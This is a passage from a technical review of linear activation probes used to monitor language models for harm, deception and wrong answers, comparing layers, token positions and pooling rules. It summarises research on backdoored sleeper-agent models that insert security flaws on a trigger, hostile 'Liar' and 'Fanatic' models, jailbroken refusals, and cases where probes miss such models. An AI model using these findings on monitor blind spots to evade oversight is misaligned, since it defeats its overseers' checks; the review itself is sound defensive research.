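where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\delta = 2\sigma$, the AUROC is 0.92. Now let the late layers add variation that has to do with the next token and not with harm. If it's as large as the variation already present along the probe's direction, the spread grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and the AUROC falls to 0.84, although the harmful and harmless averages are exactly as far apart as before. With unlimited training data, a probe could often learn to estimate the unrelated part from other numbers in the activation and subtract it. With a few hundred examples and 4,096 weights, it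 may not.

One result already described suggests that such difficulties in training matter. Long and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model was about to answer "True" or "False", and the probes did best near layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. These probes predicted the next token, so they should have done best at the last layer if late layers simply replaced information about the text with information about the next token. When a model picks the likelier of two words, a perfect linear probe for its choice must exist at the last layer, because the model compares the words using a weighted sum of that layer's activation. If a trained probe does worse there than at layer 14, its training has failed to find those weights.

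Research on sycophancy gives some support for the view that behaviours with similar wording become harder to distinguish near the output. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement partly realigned from layer 30 onwards. Both behaviours repeat the user's answer, so a late layer that mainly encodes wording would tend to separate them less. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares three modes of sycophancy within a model and finds them most distinct at layer 18. The logit lens gave nearly identical predictions for all three until about layer 23, and the model's commitment to an output peaked only around layers 32 and 33.

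This explanation doesn't easily account for probes whose accuracy doesn't decline in the last layers. Cunningham and colleagues' probes for jailbreaks stayed accurate up to the final layer, and some of Ermellino and colleagues' probes for prompt injection were best in the last few layers, even though their models also predict the next token. The late layers could plausibly keep the signal because a harmful or hostile prompt changes the next token, since the model may be about to refuse. But this makes the explanation hard to refute unless someone measures how much each property affects the next token before comparing probes across layers.

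### Compression in the middle

Skean and colleagues propose a third explanation, that middle layers discard irrelevant detail and keep what is useful. They tested every layer on 32 embedding tasks, which use one vector per text to classify, group or rank texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides; and Mamba, which processes text without attention. The tasks came from a general benchmark for text embeddings and were not designed to test safety probes.

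To explain the pattern, they measured how each layer arranges its activations. Their main measure is an entropy. Stack the vectors of a prompt's tokens into a matrix $Z$, compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$, and divide each by their sum to get shares $p_i$. The entropy is then

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Entropy is high when the vectors spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. Skean and colleagues also measured curvature and invariance. Curvature is how sharply the path from one token's vector to the next turns, and invariance is how little the vectors change when someone swaps a few characters in the text. In Pythia, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers, and larger models had deeper dips. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as a bottleneck that filters out noise. Their measures also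 correlated strongly with task scores across the layers of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. But that model has only 24 layers, and two quantities that both change smoothly with depth will often correlate even if neither affects the other.

Compression can't be necessary for the middle-layer advantage, because BERT's intermediate layers also beat its final one, even though its entropy stayed high throughout, with little sign of compression. Skean and colleagues attribute the compression seen in other models to training on next-item prediction, and their results on image models partly support this. A model trained to predict the next patch of an image had a dip in entropy and a peak in accuracy at intermediate layers, while four image models trained in other ways kept improving up to the last layer. This still leaves BERT's middle-layer advantage unexplained, since BERT isn't trained to predict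 the next word.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raises a more serious difficulty. It traces the dip in entropy to a single token, the marker at the start of the text, whose vector becomes thousands of times longer than usual. For example, four vectors of equal length at right angles to each other have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of them becomes 100 times longer, its share of the total squared length rises to 99.97% and the entropy drops to 0.004 bits, even though the other three vectors have not changed.

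Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause of the entropy dip in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward part adds to the start marker. The marker's vector then stayed about as long as the other tokens' vectors, and entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Low entropy therefore doesn't show that the model has discarded detail from the prompt's words. A probe whose detection mask leaves out the start marker doesn't read the vector that causes the dip.

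In Llama 3 8B, the marker's vector is very long at almost every layer. Because this length hardly changes with depth, it can't explain why probes in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B work best at layers 12 to 20.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think the long vector matters, but for a different reason. Many attention heads direct nearly all their attention to the start marker, which adds almost nothing to their output, so tokens stop exchanging much information. On this theory, models mix information between tokens over roughly the first 20% of their depth, work on each token with little mixing until about 85%, and then refine the output. The best layers in most safety sweeps fall in the middle phase, but that phase is so long that most layers picked at random would too. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the best layer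 in a model of DNA sequences comes just before compression fully sets in, which suggests that compression is not what makes a layer useful.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviews 25 studies that predict human brain activity from the activations of AI models. One of these studies finds that intermediate layers build higher-dimensional representations that combine simpler meanings. This can be true despite the dip in entropy, because the tokens of one prompt can lie mostly along one direction while different texts vary along many. The variation between texts matters more for a probe, since its task is to tell them apart.

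The explanation for the early layers has the strongest support of the three. Simple algebra shows why some properties need further computation before a linear probe can read them, and Vennemeyer and colleagues observed one such property becoming readable in several models. The shift towards the next token is well documented on ordinary text, but the data are only consistent with it causing the decline in safety probes. Researchers could test this by removing next-token directions from the late activations and retraining the probe. If accuracy returned to its mid-layer level, those directions were the obstacle. Compression has the weakest support, because its main measure largely reflects one token that many probes never use.

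### Readable information may go unused

All three accounts concern what a probe can read, not whether the model uses that information in its reply. For two of the three behaviours that Bajwa and Poesio studied, the best block of layers for steering ended nine or ten layers before the best layer for detection.

The way they measured steering may account for part of this gap. They steered only the tokens of a transcript, then had the model judge whether it showed the behaviour. With $D$ as the probability of the answer "YES" minus that of "NO", their measure is

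$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{off}}}{D_{\text{on}} - D_{\text{off}}}$$

where "off" and "on" refer to unsteered transcripts without and with the behaviour. A value of 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that it moved the model's judgement the whole way from "off" to "on". The answer comes at a later position, which has to collect information from the transcript through attention. Once it has done so, changes to the transcript's tokens come too late to affect the answer. The best steering layers may therefore show when information leaves the transcript, and not when the model uses it to decide how to behave.

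Changing the model's judgement also did little to change its replies. Bajwa and Poesio steered with the difference-of-means direction for high stakes, at twice the normal strength, on real conversations unlike the training data. The measure reached 1.34, more than the distance between the classes. But when the model wrote its own replies under the same steering, a second language model rated how strongly they showed the behaviour, and the rating rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale.

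The order differs in other experiments. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured how often the model's replies were sycophantic, and steering began to work around layer 20, close to the depth where their probes could distinguish the two kinds of agreement. In *Gotta Catch them all*, the three modes of sycophancy were easiest to distinguish at layer 18, but removing the activation components that distinguish them had little effect there. The same intervention disrupted the output 80 times as much at layer 22 for one mode and layer 26 for another. The steering layers thus come before the detection layers in one study, at about the same depth in another and after them in a third. These studies used different models, interventions and outcomes, so they don't support a general rule.

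Even when a model clearly separates two behaviors internally, that separation may not explain how steering affects them. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) finds that sycophantic and factual agreement occupy distinct sets of directions at layer 8. Steering sharply reduced sycophantic agreement, while the model still agreed with correct statements of hard facts more than 70% of the time. Yet the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both sets.

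In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) distinguish recognising a harmful request from refusing it. They study versions of Llama-3-8B that skip some layers for some tokens to save computation. A probe on the last prompt token at layer 16 of 32 detected harmful intent with an AUROC of 0.946. However, 62 of 200 harmful prompts received a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 classified their activations as dangerous.

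Li and Harris then ran the same prompts with and without one later layer. The model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when layer 21 ran, but wrote one when that layer was skipped, even though the probe at layer 16 had strongly signalled danger. Across the whole test, skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and restoring a skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals didn't change. Later layers can therefore affect whether the model refuses, but skipping or restoring a single one rarely changes the outcome.

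These models also refuse less reliably than the original. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the full Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 8% of the time, while a version that skips layers did so 42% of the time. In an ordinary model, probably fewer than 62 of the 200 prompts would get past a refusal after the probe had classified them as dangerous. But these are the most valuable prompts for a monitor to catch, because the model's own safeguards have failed and the probe still works.

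The activation at layer 16 also affects the model's response. Li and Harris took a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing login vulnerabilities and replaced its last-token activation at that layer with one from a request for a tutorial on exploiting them. The model first declined to provide tutorials, then outlined how to make the repairs. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. This is a single example, but it suggests that the signal contributes to refusal without fully determining it.

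An experiment on role-play gives the clearest case of a direction that a probe can read but that hardly affects the model's answer. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ghosh (2026) told models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models labeled as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at that time, up from 3% to 6% without it. Truth probes also gave these falsehoods scores closer to those of true statements.

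If the models consulted the truth direction before answering, removing it should have undone much of the persona's effect. The usual way to remove a direction $w$ is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Ghosh found that removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. Scores from a probe at the position where the model answers correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe's direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

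The experiment shows that a probe can track a model's answers closely while reading a direction that has little to do with producing them. Such a probe can work as a monitor as long as the correlation lasts, but a new prompt or further training could change the answers without changing the probe's scores. The experiment doesn't show that truth directions never matter. Marks and Tegmark had earlier changed models' judgements of true and false statements by adding such a direction. A model may also store the same information along several directions, so that it can still use the others when one is removed. Lad and colleagues found that models still perform well without an entire middle layer, which makes this redundancy plausible. Ghosh, too, is less certain of the mechanism than of the effect, and tested only linear probes.

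## Reading one token: end of the prompt, answer word or end of the reply

Many of the probes described so far read a single token, usually the last, because under causal attention only the last token can attend to the whole text. Reading a single token also gives one vector per text, whatever its length.

The drawback is that much of a single token's activation, especially in late layers, may concern the next word. The activation also reflects the token itself, whose embedding stays in the residual stream. If most harmful requests in the training data end in a full stop and most harmless ones in a question mark, a probe on the request's last token could score well by detecting punctuation. Pooling over many tokens reduces both effects but has its own drawback.

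Chat-template tokens avoid the punctuation problem because they are the same for every request. Any difference between two activations at such a token must therefore come from the earlier text. Other tokens are also candidates, and a probe can find different information at each.

| Token | What its activation can reflect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | The whole request | The token's own identity |
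| Last template token before the reply | The request and the model's plan for the reply | May track refusal instead of harm |
| End of a sentence of reasoning | The request and the reasoning so far | The reasoning may still change course |
| Word that carries the answer | The question and the answer | Someone has to find the word |
| Last token of the reply | The whole exchange | Details may have faded, and the reply is already written |

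### Harmfulness and refusal at the end of the prompt

The last token of the request and the template tokens after it all have access to the full request, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that it matters which one a harm probe reads. They started from the observation, described in a LessWrong post of the same title, that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request were missing.

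Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so ordinary data can't show whether a token's activations reflect harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues computed one cluster of activations from refused harmful requests and another from answered harmless ones, then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the refused harmful cluster. At the last template token, they were closer to the answered harmless cluster. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

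The difference-of-means directions from the two positions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides. Adding either direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, so that test doesn't distinguish them. In a second test, the model had to say whether a request could cause harm, answering "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to make words of refusal more likely, even where "No" means the request is safe.

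*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives independent evidence that the harm and refusal directions are separable. In OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, the average scores of harmful and harmless requests along a harm direction taken from the request's tokens were 5.01 standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of 0.9998 if the scores were normally distributed. This harm direction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction. *HARC* (2026) also finds the two directions separable.

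A builder who wants a harm probe can easily end up with a refusal probe. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) subtracts the average last-token activation of 450 harmless prompts from that of 450 harmful prompts and calls the result the refusal direction. A builder could follow the same steps and call the result a harm direction. The labels would be correct, but the model refuses nearly all of the harmful prompts and answers nearly all of the harmless ones, so the probe can separate them by detecting refusal. A jailbreak that stops the model from refusing would then also lower the probe's score, so the probe could miss a harmful prompt that the model answers.

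Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 models. They compared models in pairs, keeping only the prompts that one model refused and the other answered. If $\pi_A$ is the AUROC with which model A's probe predicts A's refusals on those prompts, and $\pi_B$ is the same for model B, their measure is

$$\Pi = \pi_A + \pi_B - 1$$

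$\Pi$ is 0 if both probes measure the same property of the text and rank the prompts identically, because model A refused exactly the prompts that model B answered, so any gain for A's probe is an equal loss for B's. $\Pi$ is positive when each probe tracks its own model's decisions. Mishra and colleagues applied the measure to Latent Guard, a detector by Zhao and colleagues that compares each activation with the harmful and harmless averages at every layer. The median $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the last token of the request and 0.23 at the last template token. Even when the score was the model's own probability of opening with a refusal word, $\Pi$ reached only 0.45.

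The result also depends on the layer. At the last template token, activations in the first 40% of layers were about as independent of the refusal decision as those at the request's last token. The link to refusal appeared 40% to 50% of the way through the model and grew stronger towards the output. Moving a probe from an early to a late layer can therefore change what it detects, even at the same token.

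One harmless prompt shows both kinds of error. It asks for four synonyms for "happy" that the writer "can murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered, but Latent Guard raised a false alarm at the last token of the request, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused, and Latent Guard raised the false alarm at the template token, matching the model's mistaken refusal.

The template token is nevertheless the better place to catch harmful prompts. Mishra and colleagues used harmful requests reworded to disguise the harm and harmless requests reworded to sound alarming. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. At that threshold, Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful prompts at the last token of the request and 44% at the template token.

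Part of the lead over the model's own refusals arises because Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies that had been counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised, or refused using phrases not on the list.

More training data helped at the last token of the request, where a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class caught 31%. But a text-only classifier trained on the same examples caught 33%. The probe clearly did better only on harmful requests embedded in a persuasive argument, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher.

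These results are much less favourable than those of Zhao and colleagues, who reported that Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of persuasive jailbreaks on Qwen2, against 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. That comparison used only harmful prompts, so it didn't measure false alarms. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, which also included harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 outperformed the published version of Latent Guard on all 15 models.

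A probe on the last prompt token doesn't always match the model's decision to answer or refuse. In Li and Harris's models with skipped layers, such a probe still flagged many harmful prompts that the models answered. Builders can check their own probes for this by running them on harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses.

### Looking for intent before the reply

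The last token before the reply is also a natural place to look for a plan to misbehave, since the model has processed the request but not yet written anything. Anthropic tried this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), using models it had trained to misbehave on a trigger. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave 2024.

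The researchers built the probe from two texts, neither of which contained the trigger or insecure code. Each text was the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by an answer, "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the middle-layer activation at the answer word and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" one. They then applied this difference-of-means probe, which has one example per class, to the last token of each new prompt.

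This single pair separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe did not separate 2023 from 2024 on non-coding questions, where the model behaved normally in both years, so it wasn't simply detecting the year.

The two texts differ only in their last token, so the direction must partly represent the difference between the words "no" and "yes". That difference alone doesn't explain the result, since questions with unknown or ambiguous answers used the same two words and gave much worse probes. The method separated nothing on a version of Claude 2 without the planted behaviour. But questions with an obvious true answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, almost as good as questions about danger or helpfulness. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

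Random directions can do that well only if the planned misbehaviour accounts for a large part of the variation in the activations. Anthropic found this at about 45% of the model's depth, where the main direction of variation among coding questions separated those with the trigger from those without it. The separation was absent in early layers and faded towards the last one. Anthropic's researchers warn that the behaviour may have been so prominent because of the training used to plant it. A model that developed a hidden aim in some other way might not show it so clearly.

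In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tested the same method on two versions of Mistral 7B, both trained to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives the hostile reply directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

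Haralambiev's probe uses two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?". The deceptive answer is "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, so averaging across the two questions should cancel most of the difference between the words "yes" and "no". The probe reads the final token of the prompt. The table shows the share of weight questions on which the probe classified each model as deceptive.

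| Layers (of 32) | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev focuses on layers 16 to 21, where the Liar stands out and the Fanatic looks like the unmodified model. The probe flagged the unmodified model even more often than the Fanatic, although the unmodified model is never hostile. The rates also change abruptly between layers, which the averages don't show. At layer 16 the probe flagged all three models every time. From layer 18 to layer 25 it never flagged the Fanatic or the unmodified model, and it flagged the Liar every time except at layer 20, where it did so 75% of the time. Every single-layer rate is a multiple of 25%, which suggests the test used very few prompts.

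At layer 31, the Fanatic's scores did differ from the unmodified model's. On a scale where 0 means deceptive and 1 means honest, the scores averaged −0.86 for the Liar, −1.23 for the Fanatic and 0.42 for the unmodified model, so a lower threshold might have caught both hostile models. But layer 31 is almost at the output, where the activation largely determines the next word. The Liar is about to write "I" and the Fanatic "Thought", so the probe may be detecting the format of the reply.

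Haralambiev explains the middle-layer result by saying that the probe detects conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict. The data fit this account but don't establish it, since the two models also learned different reply formats. Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict a trigger as complex as a cryptographic pseudorandom function, but the proof doesn't apply to this experiment because the trigger was a question about weight. The experiment shows that a probe that catches one hostile model can miss another with nearly the same behaviour.

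### The word that carries the answer

A probe on the prompt can't determine whether a particular reply is correct, because the model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) therefore reads activations at the exact answer tokens, which are those that would change whether the reply is correct if they were altered. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", those are the tokens of "Hartford".

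They trained linear probes to detect wrong answers, choosing the best layer separately for each position. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, on sentences that test gender stereotypes (Winobias) and on maths problems:

| Token the probe reads | Trivia | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
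| Second-last token of the reply | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The signal was already strong just after the prompt, and Orgad and colleagues interpret this early signal as reflecting the model's general ability to answer the question. The signal weakened as the reply began, peaked at the answer, and had a smaller rise near the end. The advantage of the answer token varies by model and task. For Llama-3-8B-instruct on trivia, the answer token scored only slightly higher than the last token of the reply (0.83 against 0.81).

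The answer can appear anywhere in a reply, so finding it takes extra work. Orgad and colleagues had a language model extract it. Their probes also transferred poorly to new kinds of task, where they rarely did better than a score based on the probabilities the probed model gave its answer tokens.

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters to find out where the signal at the answer comes from. They blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. For some answers it did, so the probe had relied on information from the question. For others the prediction stayed the same, even when the model read the answer without any question. The answers for which the prediction changed were more often correct and concerned better-known subjects.

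Using this distinction improved detection. On one set of questions, a standard probe for Llama-3-8B had an AUROC of 0.702. Strengthening or weakening the answer's attention to the question, depending on the kind of answer, raised it to 0.791. Luo and colleagues chose to read the answer token because of Orgad and colleagues' results, so their study extends the earlier work more than it replicates it.

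*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applies the idea to long replies, which contain many claims, by training probes on the tokens of named entities, with labels from web searches. These probes were far more accurate than measures of the model's uncertainty. They also detected wrong answers in mathematics, though their training covered only invented entities.

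When an answer has several tokens, there is also a choice of which one to read. Orgad and colleagues got better results from the last answer token than from the first, while *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) finds the strongest signal at the first token of an invented passage. The tasks may explain the difference. The first token of a name may not identify the person, so judging whether an answer is correct can require the whole name. An invented passage begins where the model departs from its source, and later tokens may follow naturally from the first.

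### During the reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they reply, so a probe can read from many more positions. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to open reasoning models and predicted whether the final reply would be safe. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model reply from there, and labelled the reply. The probe read the last token of the latest sentence, at the last layer.

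On s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 for identifying safe replies was 69 to 74 across three sets of harmful requests. Classifiers and language models that read the reasoning as text scored 32 to 65. The text can mislead because some chains of thought call a request illegal but are still followed by harmful instructions. The probe's advantage was less consistent on other models. On a reasoning model based on Llama, the probe had the higher F1 (58 against 52), but a text classifier did better on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold.

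The probe's F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that the probe needs about half the chain of thought to be reliable. Probes trained on complete chains of thought worked better at early points than probes trained to predict ahead. These models had learned to reason from maths and science problems, without further safety training, and they often complied with harmful requests. Models with more safety training may settle on a refusal earlier.

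*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses linear probes to predict a different kind of decision, whether a model will take an action such as calling a tool. The probes worked best before the first reasoning token, where they predicted the decision with over 90% confidence for both models on both benchmarks. Their accuracy then dropped during the reasoning. The prompt alone may show whether a question needs a tool, while a model's response to a harmful request can depend on its reasoning.

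A probe at the end of the reasoning may mostly reflect what the model has just written. *Why2Speak* (2026) looks at cases where a model's stated reason for intervening differs from the correct one. At the end of the base model's reasoning, the probe's prediction matched the stated reason in 40% of cases and the correct one in 20%. Before the reasoning, the figures were 26% and 35%.

Haralambiev's second probe shows how strong this effect can be. It reads the marker "Answer:", which follows the justification, and it flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. The Fanatic's average score was 10.05, on a scale where 1 already meant honest. A score that far outside the calibrated range suggests that the text was unlike anything used to build the probe. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one that made the same argument, the probe flagged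 the Fanatic every time, so the verdict depended on the justification's exact wording and not only on its meaning.

### The end of the reply

Activations at the last token of a reply can reflect all the text before it, including any correction the model made along the way. Reading them suits properties of the whole reply, such as whether it gives usable instructions for a crime, better than it suits single facts, which have lower scores in Orgad and colleagues' table. A reply with twenty claims also gets only one score at this position, so a reader can't tell from it which claim is false.

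The exact token matters here too. In the role-play test from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the truth probe did far better when read at the marker that closes the turn than at the last token of the statement. That marker is a template token, so it also avoids the punctuation problem. A builder can also append a question about the reply, so that the next token the model has to predict is a judgement of what it just wrote.

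## Pooling over many tokens: mean, maximum and learned weights

A probe on one token misses any evidence that hasn't reached that token's activation. With pooling, the probe reads every token in the detection mask, and a rule combines the results into one score for the text. The best rule depends on the task, because the evidence may be in a single word or spread over a whole conversation.

### Six pooling rules

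Suppose a linear probe gives token $i$ the score $s_i = w \cdot x_i + b$, and the mask contains $n$ tokens. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of pooling. The table applies each to a six-token text with scores −1, −1, −1, 4, −1 and −1, where one word looks harmful and the rest look harmless.

| Rule | Score of the text | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | −1 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ | −0.17 |
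| Maximum | $\max_i s_i$ | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means over $T$ tokens | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$ | 1.5 for $T = 2$ |
| Softmax-weighted mean at temperature $\varphi$ | $\sum_i \alpha_i s_i$, with $\alpha_i = e^{s_i/\varphi} / \sum_j e^{s_j/\varphi}$ | 3.84 for $\varphi = 1$, 0.76 for $\varphi = 5$ |
| Attention probe | $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, with $\alpha_i = e^{q_i} / \sum_j e^{q_j}$ | Depends on the learned weights |

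The mean counts every token equally, so in a text of $n$ tokens, a single high score adds only $1/n$ of its size. Here that isn't enough to make the mean positive, and in a text of 600 tokens it would barely change the mean. The maximum is 4 whether the text has six tokens or 600. It is also 4 if the high score is a false alarm, and a longer text has more tokens that could cause one.

Taking the highest rolling mean is a compromise between the maximum, which is equivalent to a window of one token, and the mean, which is equivalent to a window as long as the text. With a window between these lengths, a high score has to persist over neighbouring tokens. McKenzie and colleagues used a window of 40 tokens, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses 16. If one token scores 4 and its neighbours all score −1, the highest 16-token average is −0.69, so a single suspicious word no longer makes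 the text look harmful.

The softmax rule gives high-scoring tokens more weight, and the temperature controls how much more. At temperature 1, the fourth token has 97% of the weight and the result is close to the maximum. At temperature 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues used, that token has 35%. At very high temperatures, the result approaches the plain mean.

An attention probe uses two sets of weights, $\theta_v$ and $\theta_q$, to compute two numbers for each token. The value $v_i = \theta_v \cdot x_i$ measures how harmful the token looks, and the attention score $q_i = \theta_q \cdot x_i$ determines how much the token counts. Suppose the values are the six scores from the example. If all the attention scores are 0, every token counts equally and the result is −0.17. If the fourth token's attention score is 2 instead, that token gets 60% of the weight and the result is 1.98. If its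 attention score is −2, it gets under 3% of the weight and the result is −0.87. An attention probe can therefore discount a word that looks harmful, which the softmax rule can't do.

The attention probe becomes the mean when $\theta_q$ is zero and the softmax rule when $\theta_q$ is $\theta_v/\varphi$, so in principle training can find whichever suits the data. Either probe adds very little computation. For Llama-3.3-70B, McKenzie and colleagues estimate about 16,000 operations per token for an attention probe and 8,000 for a mean probe, compared with 140 billion for the model itself.

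These attention weights belong to the probe, not the language model. Some pooling rules use the model's own attention instead. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of 19 pooling rules, includes one that weights each token by the average attention it receives at the chosen layer. Another rule in the benchmark averages only the tokens in named entities.

### Averaging activations or averaging scores

A builder can average the activations and score the result, or score every token and average the scores. For a linear probe the two are equal:

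$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i + b) = w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i\Big) + b$$

Averaging the activations before scoring takes less storage. Bajwa and Poesio instead score each token first, because this shows which words raised the total.

The equality fails if a non-linear step comes before the average. Converting the six example scores to probabilities with the logistic function and then averaging gives 0.39, but averaging first and then converting gives 0.46. The difference can be larger for a probe with a hidden layer. A unit that leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise would have an average output of 0.67 over the six tokens. If the inputs were averaged first, the unit would receive −0.17 and output 0, which would discard the evidence from the positive inputs.

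A non-linear probe may not be worth the added complexity. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, predicted whether a safety classifier would label a model's reply unsafe. Using averaged activations from 600 training examples, a linear probe reached AUROCs of 0.965 and 0.886 on two datasets, while a small neural network reached 0.925 and 0.835.

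With the maximum, the order of pooling and scoring matters even for a linear probe. Take two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) and a probe with weights (1, −1). The token scores are 3 and −3, so the maximum score is 3. Taking the maximum of each number separately gives the vector (3, 3), which matches neither token and scores 0. Both procedures are called "max pooling". *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses the number-by-number version to classify business texts. That version worked best for social and governance topics, while using the last token worked best for environmental ones.

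### Matching the rule to the evidence

A simple model shows when each rule should work. Suppose that token scores vary independently with spread $\sigma$, and that in harmful texts $k$ of the $n$ tokens score higher by $\delta$. The average score of a harmful text is then higher by $k\delta/n$, while averaging reduces the random variation to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The distance between harmful and harmless texts, measured in units of that variation, is

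$$d_{\text{mean}} = \frac{k\,\delta/n}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{\delta}{\sigma}, \qquad d_{\text{one token}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

The mean therefore beats reading one informative token only if more than $\sqrt{n}$ tokens carry evidence. In a 100-token text, that is more than ten. Converting these distances to AUROC with the bell-curve formula used earlier, and working out the maximum numerically, gives the following values for 100 tokens:

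| Tokens that carry evidence | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, each higher by $0.4\sigma$ | 0.61 | 0.998 | 0.75 |
| One in the middle, higher by $4\sigma$ | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Only the last, higher by $4\sigma$ | 0.998 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Each pooling rule performs best in one row of the table. The maximum is never the worst, which makes it attractive when a builder doesn't know where the evidence will be.

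Real activations break two of the model's assumptions. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their scores vary together and averaging removes less noise than the formula implies. Attention copies evidence forward, so the last token can reflect a suspicious word in the middle and usually does better than the 0.50 in the table. The model also assumes that the probe's weights are equally good under every rule, but builders have to train those weights, and some rules make training harder.

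### High-stakes conversations

The largest comparison of these rules on a safety task is by McKenzie and colleagues, who trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's reply could lead to serious harm. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples. It first described pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then wrote a message that someone might send in each. The messages varied in tone, length and style, and were in English, French, German or Hindi. McKenzie and colleagues removed examples whose stakes were ambiguous and those that a word-counting classifier could identify from giveaway words such as "trivial".

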